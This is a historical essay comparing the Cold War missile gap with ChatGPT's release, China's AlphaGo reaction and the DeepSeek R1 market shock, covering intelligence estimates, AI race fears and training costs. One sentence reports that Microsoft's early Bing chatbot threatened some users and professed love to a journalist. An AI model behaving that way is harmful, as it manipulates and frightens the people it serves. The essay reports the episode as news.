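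A Soviet display had misled the agencies before. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots seem to have flown the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least twenty. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how this started several years of overestimates, known as the bomber gap. By 1958 analysts had cut their bomber figures to nearly the right level.

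That correction seems to have made them less cautious in estimating missiles. Stoertz lists the small number of Soviet bombers among the influences on the missile estimates, because analysts presumed that the Soviets had given up bombers in favour of missiles. He recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986) that the expected bombers were failing to appear while evidence of progress on missiles accumulated. The presumption was partly right, since the Soviets had turned to missiles, but most of those they deployed could reach only Europe and other nearby regions.

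The American armed services also had a stake in the estimates. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay in a CIA collection, Bird and Bird note that government directives limited the CIA mainly to economic and scientific intelligence and left military intelligence to the services. In 1960 and 1961 the Air Force, which ran the bombers and the American ICBMs, gave higher figures than the CIA, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower ones. This does not prove that any officer shaded an estimate. The Air Force's intelligence chief had a consistent argument, that the Soviets would settle for nothing less than "decisive military superiority". But someone who believed that would expect a large force whatever the photographs showed.

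Officials who used the estimates saw less harm in a number that was too high than in one that was too low. In May 1958 James Killian, the president's science adviser, told the National Security Council that the Soviets were about a year ahead in longer-range missiles, mainly because they had started sooner. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, wondered if the presentation overstated Soviet abilities. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th NSC meeting of the NSC* (1958), he added that it might be well to overestimate those abilities, although officials should bear in mind that they might be doing so.

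On 14 August 1958 John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for re-election, said that the United States could afford to "close the missile gap", which may be the first recorded use of the phrase. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Even the Air Force's estimate in February 1960 was much lower, at 800 including missiles in reserve. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

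Historians still argue about whether Kennedy believed his own claims about a missile gap. In July 1960 Eisenhower arranged for military and intelligence officials to brief him, and some people take his continued talk of the gap as proof of cynicism. But the briefers probably could not have told him that the gap was imaginary. The agencies' latest agreed estimate was 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and Stoertz says that the figure hardly changed before the election. An honest official could have told Kennedy that nobody had found a missile base, but that the intelligence agencies still expected there to be many.

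### How the agencies found their mistake

The evidence that changed the estimate came largely from photographs taken by spy planes and satellites. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That August the first successful Corona, a secret American satellite that dropped its film to Earth in a capsule, began to photograph far more territory than the U-2 had.

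Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, looked at Corona photographs soon after taking office and said in February 1961 that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In June, the intelligence agencies were still giving 50 to 100 launchers as their main figure. According to a memorandum published by the State Department, they told policymakers during the summer that this was "probably too high" because they no longer believed in a steady build-up of the first Soviet ICBM.

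Their next estimate, in September, appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They also knew what to look for, because they had recognised that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test ranges. They listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes and found that many of the areas they had suspected contained none. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, adds that the estimate drew on material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

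Analysts had not previously suspected two of the five complexes in the photographs, which supports the Air Force's point that sites could exist where nobody was looking. But most of the construction was for a newer missile that was not yet ready. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the cumbersome first-generation ICBMs and push ahead with a smaller replacement. If so, the Soviets made this decision at about the time American predictions were highest.

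The same photographs confirmed that Soviet industry could produce missiles in quantity. The agencies estimated, essentially as they had in June, that 250 to 300 launchers were ready to fire missiles with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, mostly at targets in Europe. They had been fairly accurate about medium-range missiles, for which they had more evidence, but far off about the ICBMs that worried Americans most.

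### Why the American build-up continued

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made a speech that showed the Soviets their bluff had failed. The United States did not cut its missile plans accordingly. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Carl Kaysen, an adviser to Kennedy, asked whether the planned force was too big because it rested on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might provoke a larger Soviet force. The Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven also argued that extra weapons would soon add little, since the Soviet Union had relatively few large cities. Officials at a November meeting still set the number of ICBMs at 1,200.

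The military was pressing for more missiles. According to Gresham, General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Contractors and military units were also working on programmes that the government had started or accelerated after 1957, about a dozen by Bird and Bird's count.

There were also respectable reasons to continue. In September the agencies dropped their estimate of a large Soviet force in 1961, but they predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred. Putting American missiles in hardened sites would also make a surprise attack much less attractive. Analysts calculated that the Soviets would need several thousand launchers to threaten all the hardened missiles the United States planned. This was a good reason to protect American missiles,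 but a much weaker reason to build 1,200 of them.

In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told an audience that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be far off. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said. By then the Soviet Union was building quickly too. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that the estimates of the 1960s tended to be too low, because analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Kaysen's worry was reasonable, though nobody can say how large the Soviet force would have become if the Americans had built less.

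### Ellsberg's regret and Belfield's warning

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent these years at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir he describes arriving in the summer of 1958 and reading secret studies for seventy hours a week. He and his colleagues believed they were helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

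When Ellsberg learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, he saw that most of the studies he had worked on were invalid. The low count also undermined the belief behind those studies, that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. If Soviet leaders had wanted to disarm the United States with a first strike, their only chance had been between 1959 and 1962, and they had not built the missiles for it. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote, because the classified estimates had persuaded him to work on the wrong danger. Someone without a clearance who dismissed talk of Soviet missiles would have been closer to the truth.

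Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, draws on this memoir to warn people who work on AI. He fears that well-meaning researchers will become convinced that a rival, most likely China, is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They might then help start a crash programme to get there first, even though the rival has no crash programme of its own. He advises them to check that the race exists, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that governments need experts to run such programmes. He compares the missile gap with the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to pursue one.

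The main figure in the June 1961 estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet ICBMs, and only the Army and Navy said "a few". Belfield, following Ellsberg, wrongly says that the estimate reported exactly four. Ellsberg may have merged several documents in his memory, since the agencies later settled on four. The error matters because the agencies reached the true number over many months, not through a single secret paper, and they were still revising their estimate after September.

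Belfield also thinks the false alarm plausibly brought forward the development and stockpiling of American ICBMs by about five years. This may be right about stockpiling, but it is harder to believe about development, since the United States had attempted its first ICBM test flight in June 1957 and was spending more than a billion dollars a year on missiles before anyone spoke of a gap.

The usual defence of the analysts is that they did their best with what they had. Bird and Bird call their figures "reasonable, although erroneous", but also list biased analysis among the causes of the gap. A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it is easy to recommend scepticism after learning that a threat was empty, but people in 1957 had to weigh the chance that it was real. Belfield largely agreed, saying that American actions between 1957 and 1959 were defensible. He found it more telling that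 the build-up continued after the facts were known. He also accepted that he had not shown that governments usually overestimate their rivals, and noted that Americans had underestimated the Soviet Union when they expected it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* makes the same case more cautiously, granting that not every such build-up is a mistake.

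The defence is strongest for 1957 and 1958. The Soviets had just surprised American analysts with their progress, hardly anyone could see inside the country, and American bombers sat on unprotected bases. It made sense to prepare for a large Soviet force even if one was unlikely. But a government can prepare for the worst case without expecting it. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief asked that the estimates give two figures, the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. His own figures were 200 and 75 to 125. Both were far too high, but giving them separately would at least have let readers distinguish a precaution from a prediction.

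By 1960 the analysts had less excuse for their errors. According to Stoertz, all the agencies had the same evidence but drew very different conclusions from it. In February 1960 the Army and Navy were nearly as wrong as the other agencies, expecting about 140 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. They cut this to 50 in August and to "a few" the following June, several months before the other agencies caught up. They may have found a low number convenient, but they also treated each failed search for missiles as evidence that there were few to find.

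## ChatGPT: a public demonstration of abilities researchers already knew

When OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had been offering access to similar models for more than two years, so people could have anticipated the chatbot without classified information. The release still set off a commercial rush, and within a year governments were holding a summit on the dangers of AI. Secrecy explains much less of the surprise than it did with Sputnik, since only a few officials in 1957 had seen the evidence about Soviet rockets.

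### What people could try before November 2022

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could already write passable essays, answer questions and produce simple computer code. But it often failed to follow instructions, because it was trained to continue text rather than to carry out requests.

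In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of better-behaved models, the default for its customers. To build them, its researchers asked people to rank answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and adjusted the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. After this training, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

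OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way, using ranked replies from conversations. It started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI says finished training in early 2022. Developers had been using models from that series for months, although OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5 (AIwire, 2022). VentureBeat reported on the release of ChatGPT together with davinci-003, a model from the same series that OpenAI had just made available to developers.

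OpenAI released ChatGPT and davinci-003 in the same week. They had similar abilities, but only ChatGPT became famous. OpenAI had tuned it for conversation, which made it easier to use, and had put it on a free web page. Developers had to pay for davinci-003 after a trial and mostly built it into other software.

Google had comparable technology too. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and the company had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. Before ChatGPT came out, the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant built by Google researchers and, according to Fortune (2023), soon decided it was of little use to him. He found such systems impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". So people who had used the technology could know what it did and still have good reason to doubt that many others would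 want it.

### The surprise was the demand

Some researchers said at the time that ChatGPT was nothing special. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that its techniques were "not particularly innovative", though he thought OpenAI had put them together well. He said Google and Meta had not released similar systems because they had a lot to lose if their products made things up. LeCun worked for a competitor, and two weeks before ChatGPT's release Meta had withdrawn the public demo of Galactica, its scientific language model, after three days of criticism for invented facts. But OpenAI's staff described ChatGPT's technology in similar terms. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they saw it as a "research preview" of a two-year-old technology. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, a scientist at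 OpenAI.

Heaven writes that nobody at OpenAI was prepared for a viral hit. Fedus recalled to The Verge (2024) that about 10 per cent of early testers used the chatbot every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later took this as a sign of lasting appeal. It decided on the launch two weeks beforehand and cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to get ready.

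Thompson (2022) reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 took up to two years to gain a million users, while ChatGPT took five days. ChatGPT reached 100 million within two months, according to an outside estimate based on web traffic. The figures for GPT-3 and ChatGPT aren't quite comparable, because signing up for a free chatbot takes less commitment than subscribing to a tool for developers. Even so, they gave specialists strong evidence about demand that they had previously lacked.

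ChatGPT also made mistakes often, and people used it anyway. This was news to any company that had held back a chatbot for fear of embarrassment. The release therefore gave executives a good deal of evidence about whether to sell a language model, though it gave researchers little about what the models could do.

### Whose Sputnik moment?

Google had the strongest claim to a Sputnik moment. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, which cites Bloomberg, this meant that within a few months generative AI, which produces text or images, was to be added to every major Google service with more than a billion users. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later gave a calmer account. In City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, he says he was excited "because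 I knew the window had shifted". Executives have reasons to remember a scare as an opportunity, but his account fits Google's situation, since the company already had the technology and had now seen that the public would accept it.

Commentators in early 2023 seem to have preferred comparisons other than Sputnik. The Star's *Can AI give China the upper hand to surpass the US* (2023) mentions the popular description of ChatGPT as AI's "iPhone moment", which suggests a successful product more than a national emergency. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that some Chinese experts and investors compared it to the 1969 moon landing, an American triumph that people don't remember as a threat. In the United States, *The Generative AI Moment*, from SCSP, a think tank that campaigns for American leadership in technology, treated the release as a turning point for the whole world and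 predicted that historians would date the "AI Era" from 2023.

How much people learned about China from ChatGPT depended on what they already believed. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said in KrASIA's *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear* that Chinese AI was more advanced than American AI and that ChatGPT could start to even things out. Anyone who agreed with him should have been surprised by an American breakthrough. Semafor's *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* argued that Chinese researchers had trailed the latest American models by one to two years for about a decade, so for readers who already knew this, ChatGPT was another example of the same gap.

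### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

China had already had a Sputnik moment in AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

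Much of the talk of AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment" traces back to one *New York Times* report on the plan. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), two professors who had advised the government on the plan used the phrase, saying that AlphaGo's success made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Quartz points out that the newspaper did not name them. Axios (2017) repeated the phrase, and that August CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) called AlphaGo the second Sputnik. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the idea in a 2018 book. In a passage on Asia Society's website, he stresses that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game. The Council on Foreign Relations later stated without qualification that AlphaGo had taught China it was behind the West.

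The sequence of Chinese policies complicates the story. The dates below come from Ding; Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018); Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020); and Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | A national internet plan calls for new services using AI and for support to leading AI companies |
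| February 2016 | Guangdong province publishes a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" |
| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| May 2016 | Four national agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | Experts meet to plan a national AI strategy to 2030 |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject |
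| **May 2017** | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

Ke's defeat came too late to prompt the plan, because experts had started work on a strategy to 2030 at least eight months earlier. Lee's defeat could have prompted it, and national planning did speed up afterwards. But AI was not on the July 2016 list of megaprojects, so Lee's defeat may not have caused an immediate rethink, though officials could have settled the list long before they announced it.

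Zeng argues that the national plan largely adopted and upgraded what local governments were already doing. He cites a count of 20 AI plans that 14 provinces announced in 2015 and 2016, and says that some provinces later relabelled old plans to win money from Beijing. The count may be too high, since Guangdong's plan was about factories. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers takes a similar view but traces the plan to China's tradition of central planning, calling it "not a moonshot". He thought it contained a long list of wishes but little about how to achieve them.

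AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government, which already supported it. Ding finds that AI gained an explicit place in the main long-term science plans, and substantial funding, only in 2016 and 2017. According to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a publication from a Chinese military command centre argued a few months after the match that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" for directing combat. Like the American education act of 1958, China's 2017 plan gave national backing to things that many people already wanted.

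The plan in turn alarmed Americans, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates their fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. By February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich were complaining of numerous unfounded reports that China had overtaken the United States. Ding's rough index of AI capability that year gave China 17 points and the United States 33. As with the missile gap, people had treated what a rival might do as a sign of what it had already done, although in this case the rival, China, had published its ambitions and admitted its weaknesses.

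### The rush of 2023

Competition in AI intensified after ChatGPT's release, but some of the best-known moves had begun earlier. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and newspapers reported in October 2022 that the two were discussing another large investment. The deal they announced in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, was therefore not simply a reaction to the chatbot. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, senior officials in the Biden administration became more worried about artificial general intelligence and about what would happen if China reached it first. This gave them a new reason to keep the export restrictions.

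Google's response is easier to attribute to ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) noted in January that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, had just told *Time* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Google announced a rival called Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, during what Fortune calls a "frantic six months". In April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to speed up its work. OpenAI's lead from ChatGPT did not last. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" three years after Google did.

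Chinese companies moved just as quickly. Baidu introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and Alibaba followed in April. That month, Fortune (2023) reported that state media were already warning investors of a "valuation bubble". The companies had a commercial motive as well as national rivalry. Stars and Stripes (2023) noted that ChatGPT and Bard were effectively barred from China, and that local companies had previously done well there without American competitors. ChatGPT had shown them that a large market existed, and they could win much of it. A year after the release, the South China Morning Post still described American companies as the leaders.

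According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times as much as in 2022. But private investment in AI as a whole fell by about 7 per cent. Investors were moving money towards products like ChatGPT rather than increasing their total investment in AI.

### Calls for restraint

After ChatGPT's release, prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development, whereas few people had responded to Sputnik by demanding that the United States stop building rockets. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. No major laboratory announced such a pause.

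On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no policy proposal, which made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while their companies continued to build larger models.

Governments acted in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration committed them to little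 beyond further cooperation, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

As in 1958, some proposals predated the shock. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and by that November governments were discussing how it should treat general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks. ChatGPT made the subject much harder to avoid. In June 2023 the European Parliament added detailed duties for the makers of such models. Negotiators agreed on the final rules in December, after France, Germany and Italy had tried in the last weeks to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies. The law took effect in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

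China's regulators had also started early, finishing rules for deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. In June 2023, the country's top internet censor told companies that AI must be reliable and controllable, according to Fortune (2023). Regulators issued separate measures for generative AI services the next month. Chinese officials were encouraging the industry to catch up while restricting what its chatbots could say.

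### GPT-4 was new evidence

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and specialists learned more from GPT-4 than from ChatGPT about what language models could do. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. A later reanalysis put GPT-4 well below the top 10 per cent but did not dispute that it was much better than GPT-3.5.

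Many people had used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to testers in February, ran an early version. The chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Readers alarmed by those conversations were reacting to a newer model than the original ChatGPT, and to evidence of how poorly a company could control it.

The pause letter appeared eight days after GPT-4 and used that model, not ChatGPT, as its limit. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had changed his mind partly because of what recent models could do, so at least one very well-informed observer had learned something important. The claim that experts already knew therefore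 fits ChatGPT's first weeks but not the following spring.

Polls also suggest that concern about AI grew well after the launch. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52 per cent by August 2023. The small change by December may reflect lack of awareness rather than indifference, since many people had not yet heard of the chatbot. Even in March 2023, Pew found that 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and only 14 per cent had used it.

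Legislators paid more attention too. The AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the proceedings of legislatures around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. ChatGPT, Bing, GPT-4 and the two open letters followed one another closely, so these annual totals cannot show how much each contributed.

GPT-4 would probably have attracted public attention without ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, three months before releasing the chatbot, and was already preparing to make it public. But because of ChatGPT, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, millions of people had an older model to compare it with, and journalists and legislators were already following the subject. Had OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it did with davinci-003, researchers would have learned nearly as much from it, but governments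 might have taken longer to respond.

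## DeepSeek R1: a market shock and a contested comparison

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, lost $593 billion in market value in one day, a Wall Street record. By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". People could check that comparison much sooner than anyone could count Soviet missiles after Sputnik, because they could run R1 themselves.

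### Two months of announcements

Very little of what alarmed investors on 27 January was new that day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 on its website |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model underneath R1, with a paper on its training cost |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek's phone app comes out |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 26 January | Andreessen posts about a "Sputnik moment" |
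| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 per cent |
| 28 January | American web searches for DeepSeek peak |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed in its announcement that the preview matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on two mathematics tests. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reported this at the time, along with the plan to publish the full model. V3 also impressed specialists as soon as it appeared. Before DeepSeek had published a description of it, Willison wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that it looked "very significant".

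In January DeepSeek released the finished R1 model, explained how it had trained it, and set a very low price. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the company charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview.

*Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) presented Andreessen's post as a warning, but Andreessen also called R1 "a profound gift to the world". Five days later, his firm developed the comparison in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), which described how Sputnik had turned the United States from a laggard in space into the country that landed men on the moon. Andreessen and his firm used the phrase as a call to action, and they invested in start-ups that stood to gain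 from free models.

### Why the market waited a week

Investors had plenty of time to think about R1 before they sold. Surface Area's newsletter article *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar* finds that people on social media had discussed nearly every angle by Thursday, including whether DeepSeek had really spent so little. On Wednesday, Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal had publicly asked whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or their suppliers. Nvidia's shares barely reacted on Thursday or Friday.

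By the end of the weekend, more than a million people had downloaded DeepSeek's app, and it had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart. This was new evidence of demand for chatbots, as ChatGPT's popularity had been. Chatbots run on AI chips, so that demand was an odd reason to expect chip sales to fall.

It may have mattered more that investors could now see each other paying attention. By Sunday, many people on social media expected Nvidia to fall the next morning. A fund manager who thought the worry was silly would still have had reason to sell early, just as the official in the earlier model follows a headline because others will. Markets have reacted to old news before. In May 1998, shares in EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, rose from $12 to about $52 in one trading day after a front-page newspaper article about its cancer research. *Nature* and several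 newspapers had reported the same results more than five months earlier.

Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* suggests instead that traders may have heard in advance about the plans for tariffs on Taiwanese chips that Donald Trump announced later that Monday. This would explain why shares in Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer didn't fall again after the announcement. But *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) records other losses that fit this explanation poorly. The electricity company Vistra fell 28 per cent and Vertiv, which equips data centres, fell 30 per cent, both much more than Nvidia. Their shares had been high because investors expected AI to need enormous data centres, so doubts about that need would hurt them more directly than a tariff on chips.

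Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news from ordinary market movements. They estimate what each share would have earned given how the market moved, subtract that from what it did earn, and add up the differences over several days. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, did this for 21 to 28 January. By this measure, American AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6 per cent. Zhao also ranked other companies by how often they had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. The half that had mentioned it more gained 1.2 per cent relative to the rest. Zhao found no such difference in the days before R1's release.

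Investors therefore seem to have treated R1 as bad news for companies that sell AI and good news for those that might use it. The study cannot explain the delay, because it adds up the whole week. It also starts about a month after V3, so it would miss anything investors had learned from the December paper.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the market's reactions to K3 and R1. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell 1.5 per cent both times, but individual companies fared differently. Nvidia fell 17 per cent after R1 and less than 5 per cent after K3, while the Chinese AI company Zhipu fell 35 per cent after K3. Taboga's explanation is that R1 raised doubts about how many chips AI needs, whereas K3, which was not especially cheap, was one more competitor for companies selling similar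 models. He did not adjust the returns for other news, and there was a lot of it that month, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The market reacted to K3 immediately, perhaps because investors had learned in 2025 to watch Chinese releases.

The fears about chip sales proved wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Cheaper models led people to use AI more, and reasoning models use many tokens per task. DeepSeek released seven more updates during 2025, but none moved markets the same way, according to a CNBC story republished by Vietnam Star. In *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) called the episode "a 'Sputnik Moment' that sputtered" but conceded that this was a little unfair.

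### What $5.6 million paid for

Many people heard that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers one training run of V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

- The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days with every chip running.
- Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours.
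- The final adjustments took 5,000.

That makes 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated plainly that this left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, and it reflects the cost of renting the equipment rather than buying it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of this generation, worth around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $41 million.

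R1 needed further training on top of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 chips running for 198 hours to train an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, and for another 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. This comes to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. The company first disclosed that sum in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so nobody outside DeepSeek knew in January what R1 itself had cost to train.

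The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible, although some people suspected the company of inventing the V3 figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

A fair comparison is between final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar ability, took 30.84 million chip-hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), 11 times as many as V3. Stanford University's AI Index put Llama's computing cost at $170 million, 30 times DeepSeek's figure, but at $2 an hour Llama's chip-hours would have cost only $62 million. Most of the difference between 11 and 30 therefore comes from different assumptions about the hourly price of computing.

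The remaining factor of 11 comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. V3 has 671 billion but divides them into groups called experts and uses only 37 billion for each token, about an eleventh as many as Llama. DeepSeek did not invent this design, but its engineers extended it and got more work out of chips that exchanged data more slowly than the best American ones.

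### An expected saving from an unexpected place

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued within days that V3's cost was about what people in the industry should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold each year. The best American models were roughly a year old, so a new model of equal ability should have cost about a quarter as much to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by an amount equivalent to halving the computing power, which lowered the expected cost to about an eighth of theirs.

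Amodei said that one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost between $30 million and $45 million, V3 was five to eight times cheaper, which is no better than the trend. But this result depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. Amodei preferred the higher rate because the older one left out improvements in hardware and he believed progress had sped up. He also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls on selling chips to China.

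He also conceded that DeepSeek's engineering was impressive and that V3 should have caught people's attention a month earlier, as it had at Anthropic. DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to demonstrate the next expected fall in cost before anyone else. In the terms used for Sputnik, V3 was weak evidence that AI was getting cheaper faster than before, but much better evidence that a Chinese company could lead in making it cheaper.

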